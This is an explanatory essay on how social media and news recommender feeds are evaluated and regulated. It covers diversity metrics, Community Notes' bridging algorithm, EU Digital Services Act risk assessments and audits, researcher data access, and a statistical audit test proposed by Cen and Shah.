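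### Metrics with a declared value

Some researchers include the value judgment in the metric and state it openly. Natali Helberger, of the University of Amsterdam, distinguishes four models of what news recommenders should do for democracy. In the liberal model, they should help people pursue their own interests. In the participatory model, they should prepare citizens to take part in public life. In the deliberative model, they should promote reasoned exchange between people with different views, and in the critical model, they should give room to voices that challenge those in power.

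*Recommenders with a mission* (2020), by a team from computer science, communication science and media law, translates this approach into five metrics:

- **Calibration:** how closely recommendations match the user's own interests.
- **Fragmentation:** how much recommendations differ between users.
- **Activation:** how emotional the recommended articles are compared with those available.
- **Representation:** how the mix of viewpoints or parties compares with the available articles.
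- **Alternative voices:** how often people from minority groups appear.

A liberal evaluator would want high calibration and could tolerate fragmentation. A deliberative one would probably want a calm tone, and would want low fragmentation because people need common topics to discuss. A critical one would accept more emotion and want more alternative voices. An ordinary diversity score, such as the average difference between items in a list, cannot show which of these aims a feed meets. For example, a feed with football, recipes and one party's press releases might score well even though its political content all comes from that party.

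According to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), the original metrics ignored the order of articles and used different scales. RADio, a later framework, puts them on a common scale and can give more weight to articles near the top. Each metric becomes a divergence, meaning a measure of how far apart two distributions are. One common formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

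divergence = ½ × sum of [p × log₂(p ÷ m)] + ½ × sum of [q × log₂(q ÷ m)]

For each category, p is its share of the feed, q is its share of the comparison set, and m is the average of p and q. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no categories.

Suppose 70% of the political articles on a news site focus on the government and 30% on the opposition. One feed has a 90–10 split and another a 45–55 split.

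| Feed | Government | Opposition | Calculation | Divergence from available articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.0265 + 0.0203 | 0.047 |
| B | 45% | 55% | 0.0227 + 0.0240 | 0.047 |

Feeds A and B have the same representation score, but A nearly removes the opposition while B gives it more than half the space. An evaluator who wants equal space for both sides would prefer B, while one who wants the feed to mirror the available articles would reject both. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) states that RADio scores are not inherently good or bad. Evaluators should publish each side's share of the feed along with the score.

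The comparison set matters just as much. *D-RDW* (2025), a news recommender, used a dataset that mentioned parties unequally, so it aimed for a large divergence, because a low score would have meant reproducing the imbalance. A metric's name can also obscure a choice about what to measure. *Democratizing News Recommenders* measures alternative voices by how far the framing of articles differs from the user's reading history, which does not show whether minorities appear in them.

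### How a bridging score works

Bridging builds in a different value, approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone can see. The model, introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022) under the system's former name, predicts each rating:

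predicted rating = μ + user term + note term + (user viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The general term, μ, reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and the user term reflects how generous the rater is. The last term is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note term is the approval that the other terms don't explain. X shows a note if this term is at least 0.40 and the note passes some other checks.

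The model starts with arbitrary viewpoints and adjusts all its numbers until its predictions fit the ratings, so people who rate the same notes the same way end up with similar viewpoints. It uses no labels for who is on the left or right.

An invented example shows the difference from a majority vote. Ninety raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1, μ is 0.3, and all the user terms are zero. All ninety raters in the larger camp rate note A helpful, and all ten in the smaller camp reject it. Note B gets 80% approval from each camp.

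| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 90% | 80% |
| Result under an 84% majority rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Note viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result under bridging | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. Adding more raters from the larger camp would not raise the note term.

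The real model also penalises large values, to avoid relying on a few ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that the penalty on the note and user terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this is like starting every note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose term would eventually settle at 0.5 therefore needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40, since 0.5 × 36 ÷ (36 + 9) = 0.4. Of 529,847 notes that failed only the 0.40 test, about a third would have passed with more ratings of the same quality.

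A feed can also use predicted approval. For Diverse Approval, one of the Challenge's rankings, a language model predicted each party's approval of each post on a scale from 1 to 5. Posts needed at least 3 for both parties, and the lower of the two ratings became the bridging score. This method works for posts that nobody has rated yet, but the researchers did not systematically check the predictions against real people's opinions.

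### Whether bridging is neutral

It is reasonable to call bridging neutral between the two camps, because the same rule applies to both and neither can publish a note just by having more raters. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that X also releases the code and data, so outsiders can reproduce the decisions.

But the algorithm can bridge only the divide it models. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two viewpoint scores instead of one. The first roughly matches the left-right divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes on Covid and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. Adding the second score reduced errors in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third made almost no further difference.

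They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of the notes closest to the centre on the second viewpoint, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Left and right rated the furthest notes similarly, but people who differed on the second viewpoint rated them differently.

This does not prove X was wrong to withhold those notes. Their note terms were low even in the model with two viewpoints. Some may therefore have been less helpful, and the current rule would still have rejected them. Requiring agreement across both divides would make publication harder, while requiring it across either one would make it easier. Andreou and Sirivianos leave this choice open because the ratings cannot settle it.

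Bridging can also hide claims that matter mainly to a minority. Suppose a note corrects a false rumour about a small religious group. Members of the group make up 5% of raters, are split evenly between the two political camps, and all find the note helpful. Only 30% of other raters do, because they know little about the subject. Average approval is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.3) = 0.335, so with μ at 0.3 and neutral user terms, the note term is only 0.035. The note fails even though left and right do not disagree about it.

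A false claim can also survive because one camp rejects the correction. In the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, a rumour spread on X that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared. Bridging measures approval, which is a poor guide to accuracy when people disagree about verifiable facts for political reasons.

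Bridging is therefore neutral only in that it treats the modelled camps alike. It favours claims both camps can accept over claims that are true, urgent, or important to only a few people. That may be a good way to choose among opinion pieces in a feed, but it is harder to defend as the only check on false claims about an election.

### What Community Notes has achieved

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, examined 1.9 million notes and found that X displayed only 11.97% of those that called a post misleading. In the United States, the figure was 39.0% for notes about scams, but 6.0% for notes about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5% for notes about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The model's viewpoint dimension matched the main political divide in each of the 13 countries studied,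 so the low figures don't seem to result from a failure to find that divide. The version published in *Science Advances* states the conclusion in its title, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026).

Speed is another limitation. In early 2025, half of the notes that X displayed took more than 15 hours to appear after the original post. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours. *The trust consensus paradox*, by the think tank ISD, reports that notes seem to have earned trust across the political spectrum but are slow and weak on polarising subjects.

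The raters do not represent all users either. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority casts a disproportionate share of ratings and is much more polarised than other contributors. Small language communities may have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% worldwide, but the gap disappeared once they adjusted for the number of ratings.

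In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked whether bridging changed the raters. They compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after X replaced its majority rule with bridging in February 2022. A score for how neatly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. In a sample of 160 notes scored by ten evaluators, average helpfulness was 15.5 before the change and 28.8 after it, but the difference was not significant. The study had no comparison group, so other changes on the platform could explain the results.

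Bertani and colleagues suggest that negative ratings may have increased because contributors need a good "rating impact" score before they can write notes. The score rises when a contributor's ratings match the final outcome, and finding a flaw in a note takes less work than checking its sources. But Alimohammadi and colleagues say the score was introduced in September 2022, the last month in the comparison, so it can hardly explain an increase over the whole period.

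Alimohammadi and colleagues attribute a different change to the score. Around the time it was introduced, the smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members moved closer to the centre. They interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people in the minority rate notes as they expect the majority to. Established raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits this interpretation. But Bertani and colleagues found that the camps were converging from March 2022, so the shift may partly continue an earlier trend.

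Less divided ratings could therefore mean either that contributors judge notes more fairly or that minority raters have stopped giving their real opinions. X could test this by exempting a random half of contributors from the score for a few months. If minority raters in the exempt half moved back towards their earlier positions and the others did not, some of the apparent agreement would have been conformity.

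## Legal duties, data access and compliance tests

A platform that dislikes the result of an audit, an experiment or a citizen panel can usually ignore it. The EU has tried to change this with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which obliges large platforms to look for harms that their own systems cause. The strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These are the ones that matter most for feeds:

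| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess "systemic risks" from the service and its algorithms every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Give data to researchers who study systemic risks |
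| 42 | Publish the risk assessments and audits |

The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 38 gives users a legal right to something like a baseline feed, but the feed need not be chronological. According to X's published risk assessment (2025), its non-profiled options typically show recent or popular posts, or only posts from accounts the user follows. The second kind still includes any accounts the user found through the algorithm. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that platforms should present the options equally, not nudge users towards the profiled one, and stop collecting data for profiling while the other option is on.

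### How X and its auditor dealt with an undefined harm

The systemic risks in Article 34 include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2025). The law does not define when an effect on civic discourse is negative, so a regulator could not tell from the text whether a small conservative shift in policy priorities counts, or whether a ranking that reduces both hostility and political knowledge makes discourse better or worse. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that these duties have no settled benchmarks, which leaves platforms wide discretion.

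X's assessment, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, shows how one company used that discretion. X divided its systemic risks into 13 areas and, for each, estimated the risk without safeguards, listed its safeguards, and judged how much risk remained. It concluded that the remaining risk was low or medium in most areas.

X concedes that its recommender system can elevate particular sources and reduce the reach of "pluralistic sources of information". Its safeguards include models that keep rule-breaking posts out of recommendations, controls such as muting, and the non-profiled options. Filtering out rule-breaking posts does little to reduce that risk, because a feed can be one-sided even when every post follows the rules. In its discussion of recommenders, X also gives no measurement of how far ranking narrows users' sources, although Gauthier and colleagues showed that even outsiders can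 measure the mix of sources with a browser extension.

In *From First to Second Iteration*, the campaign groups Liberties and EPD judge such reports partly by whether they look for risks in the platform's structure or only in its misuse. X's list of influences on risk begins with misuse by "bad actors". That framing suits spam networks better than it suits an ordinary ranking formula that favours posts people argue about.

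The first audit of X, FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), was much more critical than the audits of other services. Albert found that X was the only one of 19 services to receive negative opinions on systemic risk, under Articles 34(2) and 35(1). FTI identified basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender, moderation, advertising and data practices. X said it had assessed its data risks separately but could not produce the document.

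FTI also objected to how X treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but limits their reach. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI thought it could also create risk and expected X to assess both effects. X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required.

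FTI could reach these conclusions without deciding what healthy public debate looks like, because it was checking whether X had done the analysis. This approach keeps the auditor out of political disputes, but a company with better paperwork might pass even if its feed had worse effects. Liberties and EPD also found that the first round of risk assessments contained very little data on whether safeguards worked. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the latest round does not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

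### Enforcement in late 2026

According to Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, DSA fines had reached €870 million by December 2026. The shopping sites AliExpress and Temu were fined €550 million and €200 million, and X was fined €120 million. None of these fines was for a social media feed's effect on beliefs or polarisation.

The Temu decision bears most directly on how to evaluate a recommender. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), the Commission objected that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of properly examining its own service, including whether its recommender amplified illegal products. By the same reasoning, a social media company would have to study its own feed and could not meet its duty by citing research on polarisation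 elsewhere.

The Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, including the duty to give researchers access to public data. Its investigation of X's systemic risk management was still open then, and the list of fines includes none from that investigation so far.

Several cases against social media companies now concern recommenders directly, but they have reached only the stage of preliminary findings, which the company can contest before the Commission decides:

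- In February 2026, the Commission found that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports.
- In July, it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms among the features at issue.
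- On 6 November, it found that TikTok's "For You" feed can draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the case covers both TikTok's risk assessment and its safeguards.

All three cases concern compulsive use or mental health. The Commission has to show that the feed repeats similar videos and that the repetition can cause harm, but almost everyone agrees that a feed should not make teenagers feel worse about their bodies. In a case about civic discourse, the Commission would need the same evidence and would also have to make a value judgment on which voters disagree. This may be one reason it has moved faster on mental health.

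On 30 November the European Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding, settling one dispute. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes changes to how users report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions. These changes do not alter Meta's ranking or give researchers more data.

### What researchers can obtain

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) lets them ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and their share counts. Article 40(4) lets them request data that the platform holds privately, once a national regulator has vetted the researchers. Most of these requests go to the Irish regulator, because most of the large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

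*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, sets out the criteria for access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure. The data must be necessary and proportionate to a study of systemic risk in the EU or of measures against it, and the results must be free for the public to read.

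The second route had given researchers no private data by September 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a conference talk in which Katrin Weller of the GESIS research institute said that regulators had not yet approved any requests. Researchers also have to apply separately for each platform and guess what data exist, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are superficial. The first route works unevenly because platforms disagree about which data count as public.

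Researchers have asked for, among other things, the results of platforms' own randomised tests of new features. These could be more useful than raw logs, because a company that has already randomly assigned users to two rankings can provide causal evidence without a new experiment. But the tests usually measure clicks and time. If the company never surveyed the users, its data cannot show whether their beliefs changed, and a right to existing data does not oblige the company to survey them.

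Even an imperfect legal right to data matters, because platforms can withdraw access they grant voluntarily. Twitter ended free research access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The published reports can also be incomplete, because platforms may remove confidential passages. The Commission refused to release the full version of one of X's risk assessments. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, the Ombudsman found this to be maladministration because the Commission had presumed that the report was confidential without examining it individually.

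### The American approach and the free-expression objection

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA, and its constitution would make one difficult to pass. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. It also reasoned that the government may not interfere merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The majority did not decide how this reasoning applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

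Much of the pressure on American platforms therefore comes from lawsuits. Boutopoulou describes a multi-billion-dollar settlement in which Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to set default time limits and late-night restrictions for teenagers. Lawsuits can also reveal internal documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares what Meta and TikTok told EU regulators about their safeguards with what US litigation has revealed.

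Courts can force a company to disclose things it would leave out of a report about itself. But a plaintiff must show an injury. A teenager with an eating disorder may be able to do that, while a voter whose opinion of Ukraine's president fell slightly almost certainly could not. Yearly risk assessments should be better than lawsuits at finding small effects spread over millions of people.

The US government has likened the DSA to censorship. This objection has some force because the term "civic discourse" is vague. A company that faces a fine of up to 6% of its turnover, and does not know what counts as a negative effect, may demote lawful posts that officials dislike to be safe, even if no official orders it to.

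EU officials reply that the law protects free expression, partly because companies can restrict it too much. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* quotes an official report warning that "over-moderation" may also harm civic discourse, but calls this argument tactical. The officials are right that Article 34 also requires platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including free expression, so a company that buries lawful posts creates another risk it has to report.

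This answers the objection better for some duties than for others. Platforms can measure a feed's effects, publish the results and offer a non-profiled option without favouring a viewpoint. Article 35 goes further, because a platform that must reduce a negative effect on discourse has to shift its ranking in some direction. A clearer definition would make that duty more predictable, but it would also put the state's idea of good discourse into law.

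### Testing a rule from the feeds alone

Regulators could avoid defining good discourse by writing narrower rules. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes an audit for rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two users". For example, a regulator might require that left-leaning and right-leaning users receive similar medical advice about Covid. The auditor gives the algorithm two sets of inputs, which can describe invented users, and compares the resulting feeds. The auditor does not need to see the code or survey anyone.

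The aim is to keep the two feeds from leading a reader to different decisions. Cen and Shah argue that the inputs can affect a reader's decisions only through the feed. So if the best available test cannot detect a difference in inputs from the posts, nobody could detect one from decisions based on those posts.

The test treats the posts in each feed as random draws from a distribution, with features such as an average slant. Its starting hypothesis is that both feeds come from the same distribution. The auditor estimates the features of each feed, written θ̃ and θ̃′, and the platform fails if:

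(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ × I(θ̃) × (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2 ÷ m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

Here m is the number of posts in each feed and r is the number of features. The Fisher information I(θ̃) measures how precisely one can estimate those features from the posts. The last term is a standard statistical cut-off that depends on the tolerance ε.

The auditor's estimates correspond to the beliefs of a reader Cen and Shah call the "most gullible user", who absorbs everything in the feed and has no prior opinions. If even her beliefs would be nearly the same after either feed, those of more stubborn or distracted readers should be too. This part of the argument depends on simplifying assumptions about how people turn beliefs into choices.

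With one feature and a known variance, the left side is the squared difference between the two averages, divided by that variance. Suppose an auditor scores posts about vaccines from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable), and the two feeds average 0.20 and 0.05.

| Posts per feed | Standard deviation of scores | ε | Left side | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.090 | 0.077 | Fail |
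| 100 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.090 | 0.133 | Pass |
| 50 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.090 | 0.154 | Pass |
| 100 | 0.6 | 5% | 0.063 | 0.077 | Pass |

The average slant of the two feeds is the same in every row, so the result depends on the auditor's choices and on how varied the posts are.

### The tolerance and the number of posts

The tolerance ε is the highest acceptable chance of failing a platform whose feeds come from the same distribution. A higher ε makes the rule stricter and produces more false accusations. Checking many pairs of users also makes a false accusation more likely, just as testing many outcomes in an experiment makes a false positive more likely. Cen and Shah therefore suggest that the regulator could allow a certain share of failures. With 20 independent pairs, an ε of 5% and a limit of two failures, a compliant platform would exceed the limit about 8% of the time.

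However, ε does not specify how large a difference matters, and the smallest gap that fails the test depends on the number of posts. With 100 posts per feed, the auditor in the first row would fail any gap above 0.14, but with 10,000 she would fail any gap above 0.014, which few people would notice. Chance also affects the result. If the true gap is 0.15, a test with 100 posts misses it 44% of the time. Regulators would do better to decide first which gap is too large, and then collect enough posts to detect it reliably.

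A difference between feeds that is too small to detect for one user may still matter across a population. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts made up 17% of X's algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. If one user's feeds had exactly these shares, an auditor would need about 2,500 posts from each for X to fail the test at an ε of 5%. Only about 60 would be needed if the auditor instead measured the share of posts from news organisations, which was 11% in one feed and 27% in the other. An auditor who checked only the slant of 100 posts would therefore probably pass a feed that moved average opinion by 0.12 SD.

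### When compliance is cheap

Cen and Shah measure how much a rule lowers the platform's best possible result, judged by whatever the platform wants to maximise. They prove that this loss can be zero under three main conditions: the feed has some feature that does not affect the platform's result, changing that feature makes the two feeds sufficiently harder to tell apart, and the platform has a rich enough supply of posts to make the change.

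As in the last row of the vaccine example, if engagement depends on the average slant of posts but not on their variety, the platform can keep both averages and mix in more varied posts until it passes the test. Cen and Shah conclude that the rule would encourage platforms to show more diverse content, even though it does not mention diversity.

The first condition may often fail in practice, because users react to variety. Milli and colleagues found that people's stated preferences favoured fewer political tweets from the other side, so adding such posts could lower user satisfaction. A platform could also increase variety by adding fierce posts from both extremes, which would help it pass the audit but might make readers more hostile. Cen and Shah derived their results mathematically and did not run the audit on a real feed or measure anyone's decisions.

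### Which feeds should be similar

The test needs a list of pairs, and choosing them requires a value judgment. Few people would object if vegetarians and meat-eaters received different recipes. But a regulator who requires similar vaccine advice for left-wing and right-wing users has decided that politics is a bad reason for that advice to differ.

The choice of comparison can also determine what the audit detects. An auditor who compares left-leaning users' feeds with right-leaning users' feeds may miss a conservative tilt that affects everyone. The same tilt could cause the platform to fail the audit if she instead compares each user's feed with the one that user would get without profiling. This comparison treats the non-profiled feed as the standard, although that feed is no more neutral than any other baseline.

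Feeds can also be similar but inaccurate, so two identical feeds full of false claims about vaccines would pass. The method suits rules against unequal treatment, but a regulator concerned with truth or hostility also needs other measures.

### Who should run the audit

Cen and Shah's test requires running the algorithm on chosen inputs. A platform can do this easily, but outsiders have to approximate this with test accounts.

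| | Platform | Paid auditor | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete logs, and the power to assign users to feeds at random | Internal documents and staff, if the platform cooperates | Public data, test accounts and volunteers' feeds, with private data so far only in theory |
| Independence | Low, since the company chooses what to test and publish | Limited, since the company chooses and pays the auditor | High, unless the work depends on the company's cooperation |
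| Repeatability | Easy for the company, but outsiders cannot check | Poor so far, because reports describe methods vaguely | Good if they publish code and data, though the feed may have changed |

The paid auditors' independence is the most disputed entry. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* notes that many of the firms already had business relationships with the platforms. Their industry group also advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold conclusions on duties the Commission is already investigating, arguing that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. For this reason, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for four platforms in the first round, so the audits provided the least information about some of the platforms under the most suspicion.

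X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the same group, and BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert treats this as a warning that platforms can replace a critical auditor with a more deferential one. Other EU rules require companies to rotate auditors to protect independence, so a change is not suspicious in itself. Paying an auditor does not guarantee a favourable opinion either. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row.

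Different auditors may also reach the same verdict by different tests. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked a rule on disclosing paid promotion by influencers. The auditors interpreted the rule differently and applied it with varying rigour, yet found every platform compliant. Audit opinions on civic discourse will be hard to compare if firms cannot agree on how to check for an advertising label.

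A better arrangement would split the work. The regulator could choose the auditor and have the platform pay through a common fund, so that the platform couldn't threaten to replace the auditor. Independent researchers could specify the outcomes and the smallest effect that matters, and the platform could randomly assign users who agree to take part. Meta's 2020 collaboration with academics came close to this, but Meta had a large influence on the agenda. The platform would also have to log every change to its ranking during the test, so that others could tell which version of the algorithm the results apply to.
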